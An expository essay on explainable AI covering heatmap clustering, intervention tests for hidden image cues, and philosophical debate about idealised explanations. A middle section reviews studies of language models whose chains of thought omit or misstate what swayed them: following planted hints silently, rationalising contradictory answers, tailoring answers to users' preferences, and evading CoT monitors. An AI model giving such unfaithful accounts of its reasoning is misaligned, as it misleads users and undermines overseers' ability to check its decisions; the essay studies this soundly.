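Nobody can carefully examine thousands of heatmaps, and a cue that affects a few per cent of pictures is easy to miss in a small sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It shrinks each heatmap to a coarse grid, typically 20 by 20, and links it to the heatmaps most like it. It then looks for groups of heatmaps that have many links to each other and few to the rest. A person then examines some pictures from each group.

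SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a cue in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the software had padded other pictures by repeating their edge pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the bands at the top and bottom.

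The researchers tested this by filling the gaps in other ways. In pictures of aeroplanes, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it least. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue bands raised the aeroplane score. Plain bands had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, as the heatmaps had suggested.

SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, which is why it put the horse tags into two groups. A watermark that could appear in any corner might be split among several groups, each too small to attract attention. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this problem by grouping attributions by what they cover. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each picture, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". If $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel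 $p$, and segment $i$ consists of the $Z_i$ pixels in $M_i$, the segment's score is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p \in M_i} A_p$$

with any minus sign dropped after averaging. The scores for one picture make up a Segment Attribution Table, and averaging many tables shows which named parts tend to matter.

The averaging method affects whether a rare cue stands out. In one experiment, the watermark averaged 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051 across the pictures that contained them. Suppose, with invented counts, that 20 of 100 pictures have a watermark and 90 have a visible mane. If missing parts count as zero, the watermark's average falls to 0.0027 and the mane's to 0.0046, so the mane now ranks higher. Someone looking for rare cues should therefore average only over the pictures where the part appears.

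Hinns and Martens tested the method by adding watermarks to random corners of zebra pictures and training networks to tell zebras from horses. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy was a less sensitive measure. Even when 25% of the training zebras had watermarks, networks were only 3.6 percentage points more accurate on test pictures with watermarked zebras than on the same pictures without watermarks.

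However, this accuracy test could easily miss reliance on the watermark. Only the zebras had watermarks, and a watermark cannot improve accuracy on a zebra that the network already recognises by its stripes. Adding the watermark to horses and counting how many the network then labelled as zebras would have been a stricter test.

The researchers also knew what to look for, since they had planted the watermark and put "watermark" on the list of 12 parts to outline. A cue that nobody has thought to name may not appear in the table. The tables also keep any artefacts that the heatmaps share, because averaging heatmaps doesn't remove them.

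### Testing the suspected cue

Suppose heatmaps for a cat-and-dog classifier often highlight a watermark. The user should first turn her suspicion into a prediction about outputs that could turn out to be false, such as "Adding the watermark to new pictures will change more answers to 'dog' than away from it." "The model looks at the watermark" is too vague, because no set of outputs would clearly contradict it. She should also decide in advance which pictures to use and how large an effect would matter.

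Next, as a control, she makes heatmaps for an untrained network with random weights. If they highlight the watermark just as strongly, she has less reason to suspect a bias, but she may still want to do the test if she has other reasons to suspect one.

She then adds the watermark to 400 pictures that lack it and compares the classifier's answers before and after. Any edit can change some answers, so she also adds a blank patch of the same size and in the same place to fresh copies of those pictures.

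| Edit | Changed to "dog" | Changed from "dog" | Net shift towards "dog" | McNemar z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 52 | 8 | 11 points | 5.7 |
| Blank patch | 14 | 10 | 1 point | 0.8 |

McNemar's test uses only the pictures whose answer changed. If the edit had no tendency to favour either class, about half of the changes should go each way. With $b$ changes towards the suspected class and $c$ away from it,

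$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For the watermark, this is 44 divided by the square root of 60, or 5.7. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For the blank patch, it is 4 divided by the square root of 24, or 0.8, which chance could easily produce.

The user needs to compare the two effects directly, because they could be similar even if only one is significant. The watermark's net shift is 10 points larger, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, according to a rough calculation that treats the two results as independent. The watermark itself therefore matters, not just that something covers part of the picture.

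She should report the size of the effect as well as $z$, because $z$ also depends on the number of pictures. With 40,000 pictures and the same proportions, the blank patch would give a $z$ of 8.2, but its net shift would still be only one point.

The size of the effect also depends on which pictures she chose. If the classifier already called 200 of the 400 "dog", only the other 200 could change to "dog", and 52 of them did. The watermark then changes the answer for 26% of the pictures that the classifier would otherwise call "cat", which is more informative than 11 points. Recording the classifier's probabilities would also show effects that don't change the answer, such as a rise from 0.55 to 0.95.

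### How the test can go wrong

An edit can introduce something new, as when a grey box placed over a watermark removes the watermark but adds a box. The blank patch only partly controls for this because, unlike the watermark, it has no letters or fine lines. A scrambled version of the watermark would be a closer match.

DeGrave and colleagues' random patches have the same limitation. They controlled for cutting and pasting, but most of them probably contained no bright lettering. Swapping markers between two X-rays from the same collection would have been a stricter control, because each X-ray would still have lettering in that collection's usual style.

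The direction of the effect can also help rule out the possibility that the score changed only because the edit made the picture strange. Random noise at the border could lower the aeroplane score for that reason, but strangeness is a less likely explanation if sky-blue bands *raise* the score in pictures without aeroplanes.

Other cues are impossible to edit alone. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital as NIH with at least 95% certainty. Erasing the metal token would therefore have left many other signs of the hospital. Changing the pneumonia rates in the training data avoided this problem, but it tests what a training method tends to produce, so it is less direct evidence about a particular network already in use.

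Two cues may also occupy the same pixels. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, point out that covering a snake's body also covers its scaly texture. They instead use CLIP to find a direction in the classifier's internal representation that corresponds to a phrase such as "scaly texture", then calculate how fast the class score rises in that direction. This separates the two cues only if the direction corresponds to the phrase, so the result needs checking much as a heatmap does.

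Comparing existing pictures does not reliably show whether a classifier uses a feature, because pictures with the feature may also differ in other ways. Both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers seemed to do better on horses in pictures with hurdles, but these pictures often showed the horse from the front in mid-jump, which also made it look tall and slim. The heatmaps suggest that only the Fisher classifier used the hurdles. Pasting hurdles into pictures of standing horses would test this.

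Finally, a user who tests many cues is likely to find at least one that appears to matter only by chance. If she runs independent tests on 20 cues that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. She can correct for this by requiring a $z$ of about 3 instead of 2. The watermark would easily pass, but a cue with a $z$ of 2.3 would not.

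Readers can't make this correction if she reports only the successes, so she should state how many cues she tested, including those she dropped. She should also repeat any surprising result on new pictures. Both steps matter more with automated searches, because sorting thousands of heatmaps or ranking thousands of phrases always puts something at the top of the list.

### Would error rates have been enough?

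Error rates revealed most of the problem with the pneumonia networks. The drop in performance within each hospital could be measured without a heatmap, and anyone who compared the hospitals' pneumonia rates could have predicted it. The heatmaps added the detail about metal tokens, but the networks could recognise the hospital without those tokens.

Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues looked through the images and found that the network could tell them apart partly because the hospital stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

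The COVID-19 networks lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset. The drop persisted with simpler networks and a different way of labelling the cases, which left shortcuts as the best explanation. But it didn't show whether the markers were among these shortcuts.

Testing on outside data can also miss a cue that still works in that data. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so a COVID-19 detector that used sex as a cue might keep some of its accuracy in a new hospital if the disease was more common in the same sex there.

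Overall error rates were even less help with the horse tag, because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures. The Fisher classifier was 34 points behind the neural network on dogs but only one point behind on horses. That small gap was not a clear sign of a hidden cue, because the classifier also matched the network on chairs and sofas. Comparing horses with and without tags would have exposed the bias, but someone would have had to think of the tags first.

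The aeroplane bands are the best example of why explanations are worth using. The neural network's average precision on aeroplanes was 88.1, its second highest among the 20 classes, so its errors gave little reason to investigate.

Error rates can be a weak sign of a bias. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, planted a bias in a network by removing training X-rays of patients who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. The biased network had an AUC of 0.68 for collapsed lungs on ordinary test data, compared with 0.73 for a network trained on the full data. A developer who had only the biased network might have concluded that collapsed lungs are hard to detect. On test data with the same bias, the network's AUC was 0.81, so it would have looked better than it was.

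The researchers' explanation method ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how strongly the network's collapsed-lung score responded to them. Of the top 50, 44 were about support devices, compared with 13 for the network trained on the full data. A developer who saw those 44 sentences would know to collect X-rays of collapsed lungs without devices and measure the error rate on them. Otherwise, she might have no reason to separate these X-rays from the rest.

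## Do language models' incomplete or false accounts of their reasoning still reveal what swayed them?

A language model can explain its reasoning in its chain of thought or in a separate explanation to the user. The best-known evidence that these accounts omit influences on the answer comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

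Later models mention such hints more often, but not reliably. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, so the rate depends on the hints as well as the model.

An account that doesn't mention a hint can still contain signs of it. In one example, the prompt was a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 from a cosine of 0.8, which is 4/5. An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. The derivation is a false account of the model's reasoning, but a reader who checks the arithmetic can tell that the answer must have come from somewhere else.

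### Clues that have to be worked out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how much can be learned from signs like these in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. METR gave each model a mathematics problem that it had failed in all ten earlier attempts, and a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the model had no options to choose from, so it was very unlikely to guess correctly. If it got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

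METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, such as an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately.

It then judged the chains of thought by two standards. A chain of thought is strictly faithful if it acknowledges using the clue. It is faithful in a relaxed sense if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out. METR illustrates the difference with invented responses to the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

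| What the model writes after failing to solve the problem | Strictly faithful? | Faithful in the relaxed sense? |
|---|---|---|
| An image seems to indicate that the answer is 23 | Yes | Yes |
| It dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then it adds 7 | No | Yes |
| Divine inspiration tells it that the answer is 23 | No | No |

The models were often unfaithful by the strict standard, even with complex clues, but almost never by the relaxed standard when the clue required written reasoning. METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 such runs, or about one in 7,000. The model had to write out the calculation in order to do it, so readers could see it in the text.

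METR also tested whether someone who didn't know about the clue could tell that the model had used one. It gave another language model, o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. The 99.3% includes runs in which the model mentioned the clue, but the detector also flagged about 99% of the runs with clues that the model could solve at a glance and often didn't mention. Even the "divine inspiration" response would make most readers suspicious, because the right answer appears without any working that leads to it.

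The test was easier than looking for a bias in ordinary use. The clues were artificial, and each gave away the whole answer to a problem that the model couldn't otherwise solve. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. This prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. The runs without clues used different problems, which the model could sometimes solve, so the detector may have succeeded partly by identifying which problems were too hard for the model. All three models date from 2025.

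### When the influence is rare

Even a detector this accurate gives mostly false alarms if few answers depend on a clue. Suppose 1% of a model's answers do, or 100 out of 10,000. The detector catches about 99 of them, but it also wrongly flags 3.8% of the other 9,900, or about 376. Only 99 of its 475 alarms (21%) are correct.

| Share of answers that use a clue | Alarms per 10,000 answers | Share of alarms that are right |
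|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,155 | 96% |
| 10% | 1,335 | 74% |
| 1% | 475 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 390 | 2.5% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the central heatmaps. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 26, which is strong evidence but not enough to overcome prior odds of 1 to 99.

The detector would still be useful. Someone looking for the 100 affected answers could find about 99 of them by reading 475 chains of thought instead of 10,000. But an alarm alone wouldn't prove that a clue had influenced the answer.

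Someone who only wants to know whether the model has the bias at all can count the alarms without identifying the affected answers. At METR's false-alarm rate of 3.8%, she should expect 380 alarms in 10,000 answers if none used a clue, give or take about 20, so 475 would be far too many to be chance. But she has to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were 4.75% on her questions, she would get 475 alarms from a model that never used a clue.

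### Comparing two accounts

A false account may look reasonable until the reader compares it with another from the same model. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting any hints. The two answers should normally differ. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, it answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 to one version and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse. Its chains of thought gave one film different release dates, each supporting a "yes". The model had not learned when that film came out.

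The researchers wrote 7,400 such pairs about properties like the areas of counties and the lengths of books, and had each model answer every question ten times. To separate bias from ordinary mistakes, they checked whether the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across all the questions of one type. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched that lean.

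They then read the reasoning for 227 sampled pairs. In six of the seven models they examined, the most common pattern was that the stated facts changed between the two questions. Sometimes the facts stayed the same but the standard changed. A model might use the area of the city proper to argue that a city was smaller, and a larger measure to argue the opposite.

The contradictory answers alone reveal the bias. The written reasoning adds information about how the model arrives at them, which a user could act on. A user who sees the release date change knows to look it up, and one who sees the definition of a city change can specify a definition in her question.

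It is less certain that the models decided on an answer first and then invented reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. In that case, each chain of thought would correctly report the facts the model used. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could predict the lean to some extent from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. Either way, a user can conclude that the wording of the question influenced the answer and that neither chain of thought mentioned it.

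### Predicting what the model will do next

If an account reveals what a model's answer depends on, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, a model had to judge from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without.

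On most of the datasets, the two cases were real records that differed in one or two features, such as age and type of chest pain. The researchers tested 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. They measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

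For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 77%, that is 7 of the 30 points available, a gain of 23%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model that gave the explanations. Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusions.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were badly misleading, in that all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gains already include these failures, since they compare overall accuracy with and without explanations.

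One misleading explanation concerned a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. A reader who believed the first explanation would have expected it to continue again. But anyone who compared the two cases would have good reason to suspect that gender mattered, just as with the contradictory answers about films.

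Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were especially misleading about social characteristics. In predictions of people's incomes, explanations misled more often when education or occupation changed, but changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, with a gain of 6%, and most with diabetes, with a gain of 43%.

To find out whether models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were better, but only slightly:

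| Models explained | Gain with their own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers emphasise the difference, which is consistent across all five families. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the original model's reasoning and so couldn't report it. Such explanations probably help because language models tend to judge these cases in similar ways, so one model's reasons roughly match another's. They would be less helpful for finding a bias that only one model has.

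The predictors were language models, so the study shows that the explanations contain predictive information, not that people can use it. People often fail to use explanations that contain the answer, as the experiments with idealised heatmaps showed.

### False, or only incomplete?

Researchers disagree about what these omissions imply. Barez and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it. They consider it faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They worry about how people use it, and estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

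Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that tests with planted hints confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A written account has to condense the many parallel processes in a model's computation into a single line of argument, so it always leaves something out, and the hint may be among the omissions. They argue that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

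In the first version of their study, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. The researchers then applied other tests of faithfulness. One test replaces the chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another makes the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that omitted the hint passed another test.

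This shows that the written steps often mattered to the answer. It doesn't help someone find the hint, since a chain of thought can pass both of the other tests without containing any sign of it.

Their next experiment is more useful for finding biases. They generated many chains of thought for the same question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with $k$ as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

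The increase is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain of thought has a probability $p$ of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which rises with $k$ whenever $p$ is above zero. With $k = 16$, it reaches 0.89 even if $p$ is only 0.13. A user who read one chain of thought would then miss the hint 87% of the time. But if she asked the model the same question 16 times, she would probably see the professor mentioned at least once, and could then remove the remark and check whether the answer changed. Repetition hardly helped with the metadata and the black squares, which the models almost never mentioned however many times they answered.

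Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought, which then changes the answer. In such cases, the written argument is part of how the model reached its answer, but it leaves out why the model made that argument instead of another.

Barez and colleagues answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. But their revision comes somewhat closer to their critics' view, because it distinguishes between failures by what a reader can still learn from them. They call a chain of thought "actively misleading" if it argues for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. If a model makes an error in its written steps but still gives the right answer, they consider the account partially useful. Their mildest case is a model that takes an unmentioned shortcut. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku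 added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough lookup, but its explanation was that it had carried the one. In 2025, they wrote that shortcuts make the written reasoning "irrelevant or incorrect". They now describe it as incomplete, not false, and useful if someone validates it.

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave things out when they explain their decisions, and others still learn from what they say. Barez and colleagues respond that in critical fields we can check people's explanations against documents and other evidence, whereas readers often accept a chain of thought without checking it.

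The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both accept that a cue can change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought, and both recommend testing chains of thought by other means. If faithfulness comes in degrees, an account that omits one factor may be fairly faithful overall, but that factor may be the only one that matters to someone looking for a bias.

### Which biases leave traces

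METR's clues supplied answers that the models could not have reached otherwise, but many biases only affect which answer a model chooses from several it could defend equally well. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied one such bias, the tendency to give users the answer they would like. They tested 15 open-weight models, 11 of them released in 2026, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

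Each prompt contained evidence of the user's preferences, either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The evidence was in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as when an AI assistant looks up stored notes. The researchers checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

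Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the models received the evidence. All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the evidence came from a tool. When the researchers asked 11 of the models directly which side the material pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time, so misunderstanding the evidence does not explain the lower rates. Telling the models to say where their information came from and how it had shaped the answer did not reliably solve the problem.

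Gema and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge how far each answer had been tailored. Its AUC was only 0.71–0.73, where 0.5 is guessing, and most of that performance came from the prompt and the answer. Adding the chain of thought raised the AUC by 0.01–0.02 when the preference was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with the chain of thought in every condition.

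METR's detector did far better, probably because a correct answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning looks odd. A model can write a sensible argument for or against resettling refugees, so neither answer looks out of place. An influence is easier to notice when it depends on written reasoning, but it can still be missed. In one setting in Duzan and Stickland's *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to connect several facts before an irrelevant detail could sway it.

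Social biases can be just as hard to see. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications. Another model suggested features that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of those features. The researchers looked for features that changed decisions but that the models cited in their reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

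In one example, two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debts. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In all three tasks, every unmentioned gender bias that the researchers found favoured women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities.

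Reasoning that doesn't mention religion is therefore very weak evidence that religion didn't matter. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that religion swayed a decision, and then finds no mention of it in the reasoning, the probability falls only to about 9%, even if unaffected decisions never mention religion.

Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it influenced the decision, either. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' race and gender, sometimes only to say that they were irrelevant to the loan. Of the 30 biases that the other models didn't mention, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions.

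Reasoning may also contain indirect signs of bias. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports that certain reasoning habits, especially overthinking, help predict biased outputs even when the wording is neutral. Readers could use these habits to choose which answers to examine, but not to identify the cue responsible. When the cue is a particular word, attributions may identify it better than a model's own account, as gradients did in the hate-speech study.

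A reader is most likely to see a bias in a single chain of thought if the model has to work out the cue in writing, or if the cue leads to an answer that the rest of the reasoning can't support. If the cue changes which facts or standards the model uses, a reader may notice only by comparing the model's answers to matched questions. Cues that sway a close judgement, like religion in the loan decisions, often leave no recognisable sign in any one account. To find such a cue, someone has to suspect it and run an intervention test.

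## Can a false explanation give understanding?

The user who moved the dog into a corner learned that the classifier's output depends on position. She did not learn why, or how the classifier recognises dogs. A user can therefore find a bias without understanding the model. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an explanation that misdescribes a model can also help users understand it.

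### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on unfaithful explanations. She criticizes using a second, simpler model to explain a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't trust it if they can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

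This argument works against surrogates that give an output for every input, but an explanation can make a narrower claim and so be incomplete without being false. For example, the bottom of the picture never affected the output of the partly blind network in the Grad-CAM experiment, but nobody could replace the network with that fact alone.

Rudin's second argument is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a significant weight, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, reply that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and that the evidence of dependence on race disappears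 once this is taken into account. Suppose scores fall steeply until age 30 and slowly afterwards. A linear surrogate can't fit both parts, but because race and age are correlated in the data, it can use race to reduce some of the error. Rudin would call such a surrogate a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation.

For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a model that people can read directly. One such model uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

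The case for interpretable models is strongest for tables of meaningful features. For photographs, Rudin and Carlson's example of an interpretable network is ProtoPNet, also known as "This looks like that". But Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the image patches it shows users can differ from the pixels that mattered, so built-in explanations need checking too.

Rudin and Carlson accept that an explanation sometimes shows that a network misclassified an object because it relied on a different part of the image. Rudin also writes that an explained black box would have been enough to expose an X-ray network's use of the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment. That is optimistic, given how often people in experiments missed cues they weren't expecting. Still, she objects to trusting a black box because it comes with an explanation, and someone who uses the explanation only as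 a clue can accept most of that objection.

### Fleisher's comparison with science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends the stronger claim that false explanations can give understanding. He grants that LIME's linear model computes something different from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. He argues that it can still provide significant understanding, because scientists routinely learn from false models.

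His main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ through a constant $R$. The model behind it treats molecules as if they did not interact, which is false of every real gas. But at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result, and someone who learns the law understands something about why a sealed container's pressure rises when it is heated. A deliberate falsehood of this kind is called an idealisation.

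On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the causal patterns behind it, and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it may have exceptions. The user with the off-centre dogs therefore has some understanding of her classifier, because she can predict and prevent its failures. But she got most of that understanding from moving the dog, not from the heatmaps.

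Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. Its explanations are simple enough to follow. They show what doesn't matter by greying out parts of the picture, much as the ideal gas law sets molecular interactions to zero. They also isolate one pattern by leaving out other real ones. Biologists do the same when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

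These benefits alone can't distinguish an idealisation from a mistake. The central blob that Gupta and colleagues used as a heatmap is simple, marks most of the picture as irrelevant and focuses on one area, but it has no connection to any network. Fleisher makes this point about simplicity, and treats all three benefits as evidence only when a model also predicts well. His defence therefore depends mostly on whether the explanation's predictions are right.

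### Sullivan's test for idealisations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood is not the problem in itself, but thinks each idealisation has to be justified. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification.

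Sullivan's framework for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations has four steps. The first is to decide what the explanation is for, such as finding a model's faults or telling someone how to get a different decision. The second is to choose a type of idealisation that suits this purpose and say why. She mostly considers minimalist idealisation, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't.

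The third step turns that ideal into a rule that researchers can test. She discusses three candidates:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | The explanation gives the same output as the model for every input |
| Elimination | Removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with at least a chosen probability |

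The map rule doesn't depend on which features the explanation uses, so the COMPAS surrogate could have passed it and still been wrong about race. Elimination takes the features into account, but someone has to check it for each decision. LIME and SHAP fail the strict map rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method matched the black box in about 85% of cases, and she doubts that even 80% agreement would show that an explanation had identified the causes of a decision.

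The last step is to check what users take the explanation to mean. A physicist knows where the gas law is false, but a loan applicant who sees a bar chart of "important factors" probably doesn't know what the chart leaves out. An idealisation that is harmless to an engineer can therefore deceive the applicant.

### A surrogate that leaves out an interaction

Whether a false explanation gives understanding can depend on the question it is used to answer, as an invented lender's model shows. The model adds 10 points to the risk score of anyone who has missed a payment, and 20 more if that person also lives in a certain postcode. The postcode has no effect on anyone else's score. The lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. A linear surrogate, fitted to the four possible cases with equal weight, starts at 15 and adds 20 for a missed payment and 10 for the postcode.

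| Applicant | Lender's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, elsewhere | 20 | 15 |
| No missed payment, in the postcode | 20 | 25 |
| Missed payment, elsewhere | 30 | 35 |
| Missed payment, in the postcode | 50 | 45 |

Every score from the surrogate is wrong by 5 points, but all four decisions are right. Its answers to further questions are a mixture:

| Question | Answer from the surrogate | Correct answer |
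|---|---|---|
| Does the postcode ever raise the score? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the lender accept the refused applicant if she lived elsewhere? | Yes | Yes |
| How many points did the postcode add to her score? | 10 | 20 |
| Does it raise the score of people with no missed payments? | Yes | No |
| Would deducting 10 points from everyone in the postcode stop it from affecting decisions? | Yes | No, she would still score 40 |

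The omission harms a developer who uses the surrogate to design a repair, but not one who only wants to know whether postcode matters.

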